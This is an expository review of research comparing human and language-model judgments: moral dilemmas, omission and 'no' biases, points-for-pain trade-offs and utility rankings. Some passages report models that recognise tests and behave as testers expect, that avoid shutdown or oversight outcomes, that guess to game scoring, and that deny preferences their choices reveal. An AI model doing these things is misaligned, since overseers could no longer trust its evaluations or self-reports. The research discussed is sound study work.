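A wrong answer supports the claim that models only track correlations if the model had the evidence but failed to infer what causes what, as DeepSeek Chat did with nearly every AND machine. It doesn't support the claim if the model could explain why a correlation might mislead but failed to apply that knowledge in its advice, as happened in Okumura's study. The ratings in the null-contingency study could reflect either kind of failure.

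The claim is hard to reconcile with the best results if it covers all language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned correctly about causes whose names it had never seen, and GPT-5 chose tests that revealed an unfamiliar machine's rule more often than adults did. But Gemini's prompt supplied the causal structure, and GPT-5's machine had no hidden common cause. Neither result shows that a model given the overall recovery rates in the pill example would identify severity as something that might explain them.

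To test that, researchers could give people and models the same records about an invented illness, omit how sick each patient was, and ask what would happen if everyone took the pill. They would also need records from a trial that assigned the pill at random, to check that respondents trust those more and don't just doubt all records equally. People might also do poorly, since many of them believe a useless medicine works even when the records include everyone who recovered without it.

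## Do people and models weigh conflicting values alike?

No experiment can settle whether a doctor should help a dying patient end her life. Moral dilemmas like this have no correct answers to score a model against, so researchers compare its choices with people's. They can learn more by changing one detail of a dilemma and checking whether the choice changes.

This is necessary because a single choice can reflect several values. Suppose someone refuses to push one passenger out of a sinking lifeboat to save five others. They may object to killing, dislike intervening in anything, or think five lives too few. A researcher could rewrite the story so that the passenger will fall in unless someone grabs him, or so that his death would save fifty people. In an invented result, these are the shares of people who accept his death:

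| | Saves five | Saves fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has to push him | 20% | 50% |
| Someone has to let him fall | 40% | 70% |

Raising the number saved adds 30 percentage points in each row, and replacing the push with inaction adds 20 in each column. Researchers call the average of such differences an average marginal component effect (AMCE). *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* estimates AMCEs for nine factors in dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare, including the number of people and whether the car has to change course. It compares the AMCEs of 52 models with those of humans.

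### Stories borrowed from psychology

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used AMCEs earlier, with stories from 24 cognitive science papers. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is sitting on it when Billy, who isn't allowed on, climbs up as well, and the horse breaks. The horse wouldn't have broken without the weight of both children, but people tend to agree that Billy caused it. People often pick out whoever broke a rule as the cause.

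The collection has 144 stories about causes and 62 about whether an act was morally permissible. Two experts marked the factors in each story. In the moral stories, these included whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, and whether the protagonist stood to benefit. For each story, 25 people answered yes or no.

The team labelled a story ambiguous if between 40% and 60% of people said yes. GPT-4 matched the human label more often than any other model, on 43% of the causal stories and 42% of the moral ones. That is a poor result, because calling every moral story ambiguous would have matched the human label on 47% of them (29 of 62). GPT-4 did better on the unambiguous moral stories, where its AUROC for separating "yes" stories from "no" stories was 0.74.

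Larger models generally agreed with people more than smaller ones did. Yet models weighed the individual factors quite differently from people, as measured by average marginal component effects (AMCEs), so agreement on verdicts doesn't imply similar priorities. The estimates for moral judgments are uncertain because they rest on 62 stories from only four papers, and because stories that differ in one factor may also differ in ways nobody labeled.

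### More altruism, but also more inaction

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison with people. In the first of its four studies, several language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025).

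Nine of the dilemmas pitted self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought, and in these the models were more altruistic than people. The other 13 pitted the greater good against a moral rule, in situations such as assisted suicide. In these, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, the tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction to equal or smaller harm caused by action. The models usually endorsed doing nothing, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

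The models gave advice in response to some prompts and answered as a research participant would in response to others. In the second case, an answer that differs from people's could reflect a bad prediction of what people would choose rather than a different priority. But Dolan reports that the biases appeared with both kinds of prompt, so bad predictions can't be the whole explanation.

The two findings overlap, because doing nothing is sometimes the altruistic choice. In one dilemma, a person who hates their job can keep helping many others by not quitting. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

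A small equation can separate the two tendencies. Let a be the pull towards altruism and i the pull towards inaction. The probability of an altruistic choice is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + i)) if altruism requires no action, and

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − i)) if it does.

For people, both probabilities are about 0.5, so a and i are both about zero. For the models, the 0.5 means that a and i are equal, and the 0.9925 means that they add up to about 4.9, so each is about 2.4. On this reading, the models were both more altruistic than people and more inclined towards inaction, and the two tendencies cancelled out when helping required action. Without the preference for inaction, the models would have chosen altruistically about 92% of the time, whether or not helping required action. These estimates are rough because they come from averages over four models and because they are sensitive to small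 changes in probabilities near 100%.

### A preference for inaction or for the word "no"?

In many dilemmas, answering "no" also means doing nothing, so a respondent that favours the word "no" appears to have an omission bias. Rewording the question can distinguish a preference for the word from a preference for inaction.

404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate needs help. In another version, the call hasn't started and the person is already sitting with the roommate. In either version, a researcher can ask "Do you leave?" or "Do you stay?" The table shows what "no" means in each case.

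| | "Do you leave?" | "Do you stay?" |
|---|---|---|
| You are on the call | Do nothing, don't help | Act, help |
| You are with your roommate | Do nothing, help | Act, don't help |

Someone who prefers inaction answers "no" to both questions about leaving and "yes" to both about staying. Someone who favours the word "no" gives that answer to all four. Someone who always wants to help answers "yes" to leaving the call and to staying with the roommate, and "no" to the other two.

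Cheung and colleagues reworded dilemmas in this way in their second study, with 474 human participants (490 in an earlier draft, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*). They again found a stronger omission bias in the models than in people, and most models, unlike people, leaned towards "no" and so reversed their decision or advice when the wording changed. In the draft, GPT-4o was the exception.

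The third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Both biases appeared again. According to 404 Media, the yes–no gap averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the four models, so wording affected people less than it affected the models.

In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained further as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version with only the initial training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on people's choices in experiments. The team concludes that chatbot training probably introduces the biases.

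That is a reasonable guess, but it is based on one family of models. A model that answered almost at random would show neither bias, so the result for the version without chatbot training is informative only if its answers depended on the content of the dilemmas. Chatbot training also teaches many things at once, including caution about harm and a particular style of answering, so the comparison can't show which of them matters.

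Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share people's tendency to agree with what a survey interviewer suggests. The models instead showed a similar pull towards "no", even when "no" meant agreeing. When English questions offered "yes" and "no" instead of neutral options A and B, the number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The pull towards "no" may therefore have little to do with morality.

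### Do newer models still show omission bias?

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested omission bias on a larger set of 218 dilemmas. In one, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the driver must decide whether to have the deer killed. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the driver must decide whether to stop him.

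Someone who thinks the deer should die says "yes" and then "no", while someone who thinks it should live gives the opposite answers. Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias and two "yes" answers as action bias, because with either pair the deer's fate depends on how the story began. The table shows results for ten of the 13 models.

| | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
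|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |

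Lee's team concludes that omission bias is widespread but smaller in the larger models of a family. The first column alone can't establish a bias, because a model answering at random would answer "no" to both versions a quarter of the time and "yes" to both equally often. The difference between the first two columns is more informative. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek Chat and GLM-4.6 clearly lean towards "no", while GPT-4o, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash don't.

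The choice of dilemmas also raised the rates. The team had GPT-4.1 mini answer each dilemma from five philosophical standpoints and kept those on which at least two standpoints consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The average rate of double "no" answers across the eight models in the main test was about 30% on these dilemmas and 17% on a random sample of all the candidate dilemmas. The higher figure therefore applies to hard cases rather than to moral questions in general.

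A more basic problem is that "no" means inaction in both versions. The test uses only questions like those in the left-hand column of the roommate table, so it can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a tendency to answer "no". GPT-4o, the one model without a "no" bias in Cheung's draft, also shows no overall preference for action or inaction here, which fits a tendency to answer "no". So some newer models still behave as if they had an omission bias, but the cause is uncertain. The study also had no human participants, so it can't show whether the gap between people and models has narrowed.

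### Does it matter when the reasoning comes?

Keenan Samway, Zhijing Jin and colleagues found in 2025 that language models' reasoning before a moral choice tended to focus on duties, while their explanations afterwards focused more on consequences. A model's explanation is therefore a poor guide to what its earlier reasoning emphasised. The two can still be consistent, because someone can refuse to harm a person on principle and also believe that refusing has better results. People may shift in the same way when they have to defend a decision, so this finding is not yet evidence that people and models differ.

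Lee and colleagues changed the order directly. They gave eight models four alternative instructions and compared the results with immediate answers. These are averages over the models:

| | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
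| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the reverse situation, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Models became more consistent when they reasoned before answering and less consistent when they had to answer first. The team suggests that models that start with a cautious "no" then use their reasoning to defend it. The last instruction may also have failed because models that had just imagined the reverse situation lost track of which one to answer.

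The average for stating a principle includes one outlier, Llama 3.1 8B, whose share of double "no" answers rose from 49% to 90%. In the other seven models, the share fell from an average of 27% to 11%. For those seven, stating a principle worked about as well as thinking step by step.

Thinking first didn't always make models follow a stable value. When models thought first, 270 of the 517 cases in which they had said "no" twice became consistent, 174 stayed the same and 73 changed to two "yes" answers. Lee's team found moral principles or similar language in the reasoning in 61% of the cases that became consistent and 62% of those that changed to two "yes" answers, so a model can evidently write about principles without applying them consistently.

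### How much comes from the wording and the order of the options?

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgments can't be upheld. They found that the way researchers presented the options distorted the results. Even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" had a large effect on the answers.

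If models favour the first option and people don't, showing both groups the options in the same order will make their values look different even if they agree. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes a study in which ChatGPT and Sonnet received the same wording, options and rating scales as people. The team recognized that option order could distort the comparison and ran additional checks for it.

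Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured several of these effects separately. The study tested ten recent models on 20 dilemmas, 19 of which used the story text from Cheung's materials. Some models ran with different amounts of reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations and about 1.35 million trials.

Huang asked whether the model approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model favours the action when this takes a "yes", and p₋ the probability when it takes a "no". Then

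z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋,

where z estimates the model's view of the action and b the pull of the answer format. If a model says it approves 30% of the time and says it doesn't oppose the action 90% of the time, z is 0.2 and b is −0.6. It slightly favours the action but has a strong pull towards "no".

The pull toward "no" could come from the word itself or from its position, because "no" usually comes last in "yes or no". Huang therefore also tested the reverse order. With "yes" first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a b of −0.91 when it answered without reasoning. Reversing the order showed that −0.70 of this came from the word and −0.21 from a preference for the last option. This makes it more plausible that the same model's double "no" answers in Lee's test reflect the word rather than a preference for inaction.

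Other recent models don't share this pattern. GPT-5.4 mini had almost no pull in either direction when it didn't reason, and Sonnet 5 leaned slightly towards "yes". Reasoning reduced the strongest pulls, bringing Sonnet 4.5 from −0.91 to about −0.21, but some effects remained.

A model with a near-zero pull toward "yes" or "no" can still have another bias. GPT-5.6 Luna showed little pull toward either word, but when Huang replaced them with neutral labels, it still tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether that was approving or opposing. The strength of this tendency was 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. However, Huang's supplement reports that when two complete questions about opposite actions replaced "approve" and "oppose", as in Cheung's study, the estimates fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, and none was clearly different from zero.

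Huang also reports that every configuration had at least one bias whose 95% interval excluded zero. Each configuration had about a dozen estimates, so even an unbiased model would often produce one such result by chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the large effects, such as Sonnet 4.5's bias towards "no".

### When does the wording decide the answer?

Wording should matter most when a respondent is undecided. Huang fits this idea with the equation

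p± = 1 / (1 + e^−((θ ± m)/s)).

Here θ is the model's view of the action, on a scale from −1 to 1. Huang measured it separately, using ratings of how acceptable each option was. The parameter m is the pull of the wording, and s is how gradually the model moves from rejecting to favouring an action as θ rises.

Suppose m is 0.1 and s is 0.2. If the model is undecided (θ = 0), it favours the action 62% of the time under one wording and 38% under the other. If it strongly favours the action (θ = 0.8), the figures are 99% and 97%. The underlying effect of the wording is equally strong in both cases, but it barely changes the model's choices when the model has a firm view.

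A small effect can therefore mean either that a model resists the wording or that the dilemmas were easy for it. GPT-5.4 mini was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, and the wording still hardly affected it, so it was resistant. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and according to the equation, its small overall effect is partly the result of two larger effects in opposite directions.

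The same reasoning complicates the comparison between people and models in Cheung's third study. If most participants had firm opinions about the Reddit dilemmas, only the undecided few would have reacted to the wording, and the average effect would have been small even if the wording strongly affected each of them. Researchers could test this by asking people how acceptable they find each option, then comparing people and models only on dilemmas that both found close.

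### Can researchers measure the preference without the format?

One remedy is to ask the question in every combination of wording, label and order, then average the answers so that their effects cancel out. Another is to use ratings instead of a forced choice. Huang also let models state a decision in their own words, without listed options, and had two other models classify it. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and whenever both identified a chosen option, they agreed on which one it was.

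The three methods largely agreed. Within each model, free-text decisions correlated across dilemmas with both the ratings and the averaged yes–no answers, typically at 0.87 in each case. If phrasing alone determined the models' choices, there would be no reason to expect this agreement. Oh and Demberg's objection is therefore strong against studies that use a single format, but it doesn't show that the models have no preferences to measure.

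The agreement still does not show a value commitment. The stories stayed the same throughout, and the models' training text may have included these published dilemmas and common opinions about them. A model that repeated a popular verdict on each story would give consistent answers in all three formats, even if it would choose differently in an unfamiliar story involving the same values.

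## Do values hold when a choice has a cost?

Answering a dilemma on paper costs nothing. A shopper who says she would return ten extra euros still has them after saying so. To find out whether honesty is a value commitment for her, an observer could look for three marks:

- **Stability across wordings.** She makes the same choice whether a friend asks if she would return the money or if she would keep it.
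- **An orderly response to rising costs.** She may keep the money if the sum is large enough, but if she would return fifty euros, she would also return ten.
- **Agreement between statement and action.** When a cashier does hand her too much, she does what she said she would do.

Someone may state the same principle however a question is worded and still act against it for money. The studies of "yes", "no" and option order tested only whether answers were stable across wordings. Whether values hold as costs rise, or when the choice is a real action, is harder to study in both people and models.

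### Values that people refuse to price

Some people wouldn't sell their vote for any sum. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) call a value sacred if a community treats it as infinitely important and considers it wrong even to compare it with money. Exchanging a sacred value for an ordinary one is a taboo trade-off. In their account, part of being in certain relationships is refusing to make such comparisons, so a parent who works out how much money would make up for losing her child has already failed as a parent, even if she turns the money down.

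In one of their experiments, 228 people read about a hospital director. In the taboo version, he could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on equipment and salaries. In the other version, he had one liver for two dying boys, which the team calls a tragic trade-off because both sides are sacred. The story also described his decision as either quick and easy or long and difficult. The table shows participants' average outrage at the director, on a scale from 1 to 7.

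| | Quick, easy decision | Long, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Money or a child's life | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One child's life or another's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People wanted the director to think hard about which child to save, but not about whether a child was worth the money. Even when he chose to save Johnny over saving money, their outrage averaged 3.43 if he had deliberated and 1.51 if he had decided at once.

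People can refuse to trade away a sacred value at any price when the choice is worded one way, yet accept the trade when it is worded another way. Tetlock and colleagues point out that a community's declared values are not the same as the choices its members make. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) adds that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. For example, the director might say that the same million could save other patients.

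This complicates the test of rising costs, because a respondent that refuses however high the cost may be protecting a sacred value or may not be taking the cost into account.

### What do people do when they think the harm is real?

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and told them that another volunteer was about to receive 20 painful electric shocks. Before each shock, participants could pay up to £1 to weaken it, or the full £1 to cancel it. A random multiplier could then raise the money they kept to as much as £200. Participants had met the other volunteer and felt a mild sample shock, and they watched what they believed was live video of the volunteer's hand. The volunteer was actually working with the researchers, and the video was a recording.

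All 20 participants kept some of the money, £12.52 on average. Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do. On average, they said they would keep £1.53, and only 7% would have kept anything. The team also asked 88 other people to predict the difference, and 74% expected participants to do less harm when the stakes were real.

The two groups didn't face quite the same choice, however. In the written version, people said whether they would spend the £20 to stop the shocks or keep it, whereas in the real version they could compromise 20 times. Someone answering the written version who wanted to keep half the money and weaken the shocks had no obvious way to say so. The average and spread of the written answers are what we would expect if 24 people gave up all the money and two kept all £20 (2 × 20 / 26 ≈ £1.54).

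The team's second study is a better comparison. Fifteen people went through the whole procedure, including the meeting and the sample shock, but only imagined the money and the shocks. They kept about as much as the people with real money. A longer written description and a computer version without the meeting or the sample shock produced results in between. With groups this small, the study could have missed a moderate effect of real stakes. Still, the details of the situation seem to have mattered more than whether the stakes were real. The sample shock may even have made people less generous, since participants rated its pain at only 3.25 out of 10.

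Each group was made up of different people, so the study can't show whether individuals act as they say they would. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested that directly in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. They had 192 students rate ten hypothetical dilemmas about sacrificing one victim to save several. A week or two later, each student came to a laboratory with two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the other cage. No mouse actually received a shock.

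The students' ratings of the hypothetical dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button, although they did predict some of what the students felt and thought about the decision. Another 83 students, who only read about the mice, were twice as likely to say they would leave the shock with the five mice. The ten dilemmas differed from the laboratory situation, so some students may simply have judged them differently. But the 83 students read about the same cages, and their answers still differed from the choices made in the laboratory.

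Pressing the button earned these students nothing and spared four mice, so believing in the harm didn't make them more selfish. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticizes the habit of treating action as concern for the greater good and inaction as respect for duty. A student who left the button alone may have been following a moral rule, but could also have frozen or preferred inaction for its own sake.

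Small changes to a hypothetical question can also change people's answers. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 people said either whether an act was acceptable or whether they would do it. How close they were to the victim affected what they said they would do more than what they found acceptable. A model's answer about whether an act is acceptable is therefore weak evidence of what the model would do.

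### What can be at stake for a language model?

Neither the volunteer nor the mice were in danger, so the participants were responding to what they believed. For a language model, "stakes" can mean at least four things:

- **Points in a prompt.** The text promises points for an answer. Nobody pays them out, and the model is the same afterwards.
- **Described harms.** The text states that a choice will hurt someone, or that the model itself will feel pain or face deletion.
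- **Consequences the model takes to be real.** An agent that can send emails may treat its next step as having effects, whether the recipients exist or the researchers invented them.
- **Reward during training.** A program scores the model's answers and adjusts the network so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Only reward during training changes the model itself. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc's claim that a mistake has no consequences for a model is right about ordinary prompts but not about training. Reward still differs from wages, because it takes effect after the answer and a model can learn to give rewarded answers without wanting the reward. For example, models may learn to guess when tests penalize abstention.

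### Trading points for pain

Biologists sometimes offer an animal tastier food in a place that is uncomfortably hot or cold. If the animal puts up with more discomfort for better food, that is some evidence, though not conclusive, that it feels pleasure and pain. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, turned this test into a game for language models.

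Suppose a respondent treats each unit of pain as a loss of w points. It should accept pain of intensity i only if the extra points it gains, g, exceed the loss:

g > w × i.

If w is 2, a penalty of intensity 3 costs 3 × 2 = 6 points, so the respondent should accept it only for more than 6 points. The same weight also determines its other choices:

| Extra points | Intensity 1 (costs 2) | Intensity 3 (costs 6) | Intensity 5 (costs 10) |
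|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 7 | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| 11 | Accept | Accept | Accept |

A respondent that accepted intensity 5 for 7 points but refused intensity 3 for the same number of points would be responding inconsistently to intensity.

In the game, a model had to choose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The goal given in the prompt was to maximize points. In the pain version, choosing 3 also brought "a momentary feeling of pain". In the pleasure version, choosing 2 brought a feeling of pleasure. The researchers gave the intensity either as a number from 1 to 10 or in words, from "extremely mild" up to "excruciating" for pain and up to "exhilarating" for pleasure. Nine models answered each version 50 times. Without pain or pleasure, they all chose 3 every time.

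In the table, "trade-off" means that most answers switched away from 3 once the pain or pleasure was intense enough, and "graded" means that intensity affected the answers without such a switch.

| | Pain, numbers | Pain, words | Pleasure, numbers | Pleasure, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | Trade-off | Trade-off | Trade-off | Trade-off |
| GPT-4o | Trade-off | Graded | Trade-off | Trade-off |
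| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Trade-off | Trade-off | Points first | Points first |
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly avoided pain | Avoided pain | Graded | Trade-off |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Graded | Points first | Graded | Points first |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, PaLM 2 | Avoided pain | Avoided pain | Points first | Points first |

Of the two models not shown, Claude 3 Opus avoided pain at every numerical level. Llama 3.1 8B often chose 1, which earned less than 2 and avoided no more pain than 2 did.

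Each extra unit of pain multiplied Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds of choosing 3 by 0.06, a drop steep enough to resemble a threshold. For Llama 3.1 8B, the multiplier was 0.90, a much more gradual decline. Both effects were statistically significant.

The models that always avoided pain are harder to interpret. Choosing 3 instead of 2 never gained more than one point, so the game covers only the top row of the worked example. A model that counted each unit of pain as a loss of 2 points would refuse every offer, just as a model that treated avoiding pain as sacred would. Offers of 7 or 100 points would distinguish the two. Keeling and colleagues suggest that training models to avoid harmful answers may override any finer weighing of pain. Training models to be helpful could also explain why some ignored pleasure, since the user had asked for points.

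The results also depended on how the researchers expressed the intensity. GPT-4o made a clear trade-off when they rated the pain in numbers but not when they described it in words. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but accepted "excruciating" pain. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in about three quarters of the runs with "extremely intense" pain but in fewer than a tenth of those with "excruciating" pain. These models may have reacted to the word "extremely" rather than ranking the pains as a person would.

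Keeling and colleagues reply that a model with inconsistent trade-offs may still have a detailed representation of pain and pleasure but use it only in some contexts. This is a fair defence of their claim about representations, but it doesn't support the claim that a model is committed to a value, because such a commitment has to hold when the wording changes.

### Later versions of the game

*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) repeated the game with a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and found an even larger effect of format. The model avoided pain in nearly every run, at all intensities. Its choices about pleasure depended almost entirely on whether the prompt described the pleasure with a number or a word. It gave up a point for pleasure in about 98% of valid answers when the prompt used a number, but kept the point in 99% when the prompt used a word.

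Words such as "pain" might also lead a model to repeat common associations. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) therefore replaced them with outcomes that could plausibly happen to a model. Choosing 3 led to less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion, while choosing 2 could bring free time. Severity ranged from 0, meaning nothing would happen, to 10.

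The team tested eight models with six kinds of consequence, making 48 combinations. The severity of the consequence had a statistically significant effect on the model's choice in 23 of them, but the team found a meaningful and coherent trade-off in only five. It found no trade-off in 26. The team concludes that current models lack unified preferences.

This conclusion goes too far. A model that doesn't mind being shut down should choose 3 at every severity, and so should a model that accepts human oversight on principle. Neither would show a trade-off, but their preferences would be coherent. Here too, only one point was at stake, so a model with a strong aversion could give it up at every severity and appear not to respond to severity. The results are better evidence that few models consistently weigh such threats against points than that their preferences are incoherent.

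The team also varied whether the round was the last. A model that avoids shutdown only to score again later should have no reason to avoid it in the final round. The results didn't fit this purely strategic explanation.

### Do a model's preferences form a single ranking?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reached a much more positive conclusion about coherence. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders.

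To summarize the choices, the team gave every outcome a utility, a number for how much the model favours it. Because choices vary, each utility has an average μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives 0.5 for an input of 0 and about 0.84 for an input of 1. If x has an average utility 1 higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

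A single set of utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of triples. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each also kept similar rankings across seven languages, several phrasings of the question and different labels for the options.

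This is good evidence of stability across wordings. The lack of cycles is less impressive, because anything that ranks outcomes on a single scale will avoid them, even a program that always picks the longer description.

Critics such as Oh and Demberg argue that a forced-choice format can produce what looks like a moral preference. Mazeika and colleagues found a format effect in their own data. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to pick A regardless of the order of the options, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. The researchers interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format doesn't allow a tie, and they note that utilities predict choices much better after averaging over the two orders. But averaging would also help if the models were simply biased toward a letter, since that bias would mainly affect close choices. Under either interpretation, the average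 for these pairs is near 50%, so a letter preference can't explain the models' firm choices.

The format is a bigger problem for the study's most striking result, that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The team fitted the utility of saving N lives in each country with the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b,

and found the numbers of lives at which the two utilities were equal. If a is the same for both countries and b differs by d, one life in the favoured country is worth e^(d/a) lives in the other.

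In an invented example, d is 0.46, a is 0.2 and both variances are 0.5. The model then chooses one Japanese life over one American life 68% of the time, a mild preference, but the exchange rate is e^2.3, or about ten to one. The rate is so high because a is small, meaning that the model's choices depend little on how many people are saved. An extreme exchange rate can therefore come from a weak preference. These models also had no option to answer that the lives were equal.

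The low number of cycles is compatible with what Mikaelson and colleagues found, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still give up nothing for the ones it ranks highest. Mazeika and colleagues tested which of two outcomes a model preferred when choosing did not require sacrificing any other goal. In the test by Mikaelson and colleagues, a model had to give up a point that the prompt told it to pursue in order to get the outcome it preferred.

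### Do models act on the preferences they state?

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, which is well above chance if there are many paintings. But this test compares two kinds of statement, so it doesn't show whether a model would act on its answer. They also note that GPT-4o may deny valuing some nationalities above others when asked directly, even though its choices imply that it does.

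*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to comparing statements with actions. Models rated how motivated they were to do various tasks and were more likely to choose the tasks they had rated higher. The ratings also correlated strongly with effort and performance. Prompts meant to motivate or discourage the models raised or lowered the ratings.

The ratings were therefore not arbitrary, but both ratings and choices could come from what the training text conveys about which tasks people enjoy. Choosing a favourite task also doesn't test a commitment, because the model gives up nothing it rated higher. A harder test would give an agent a job that it could finish faster by reading someone's private messages, for example. Researchers could compare what it does with what it had said about privacy, and then gradually lengthen the route that respects privacy.

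Such a test works only if the agent treats the situation as real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that recognizes a test may do what it expects the testers to want, or treat the messages as fictional. Good behaviour in the test would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

People in experiments may also not believe that the stakes are real. FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who seriously doubted the procedure, and Bostyn and colleagues asked each student how sure they had been that no shock would come. Researchers can ask a model whether it believed the scenario too, but its answer may not be faithful. They can also make the scenario more realistic and see whether the model's behaviour changes, but any change might come from the added detail rather than from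 a belief that the stakes are real, as FeldmanHall's second study suggests for people.

### Does a consistent price show that a model cares?

A model can make orderly trade-offs without caring about the person they affect. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), models decided on a user's behalf whether to accept an electric shock in return for money. Llama had a clear boundary between the offers it accepted and those it refused. Yet both Llama and DeepSeek accepted about €1 for any shock below roughly 67% of the most the user was willing to bear. Such a low price is hard to reconcile with concern for the user, because we would not think a friend who agreed to it for us cared much about our pain.

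Experiments that attach a penalty to a choice can detect whether a model responds to the penalty, how much weight it gives it, and whether that weight stays the same across wordings. They can't show whether the outcome matters to the model. Keeling and colleagues describe two explanations that would fit the same choices. A model might represent how strongly pain motivates people and use this to imitate a person's decision, without the representation motivating the model itself. Or the representation might itself drive the model's choices, though they add that even then the model might feel nothing.

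Looking inside the network could help separate these explanations. *The Pain Axis* (2026) claims that language models represent harm directed at themselves and act on it. If steering this representation changed choices in many unrelated tasks, including ones that never mention pain, it would be less likely that the model is only imitating a person playing a points game. We still would not know whether the model feels anything. When a rat gives up food to avoid pain, the similarity between its brain and ours is evidence that it suffers. A language model has no such anatomy, and it learned from text in which people describe avoiding pain.

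## Are people and models tested on equal terms?

When people and a model give different answers, the cause may be the test. Psychologists have the same difficulty with infants. Firestone (2020) points out in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that babies may drop their toys simply because they have poor control over their hands, not because they don't know that things fall. Researchers avoided this problem by showing infants puppet shows. The infants stared longer at an object that floated without support than at one resting on a surface, so they evidently expected unsupported objects to fall.

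Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the evidence for a difference. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak English, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

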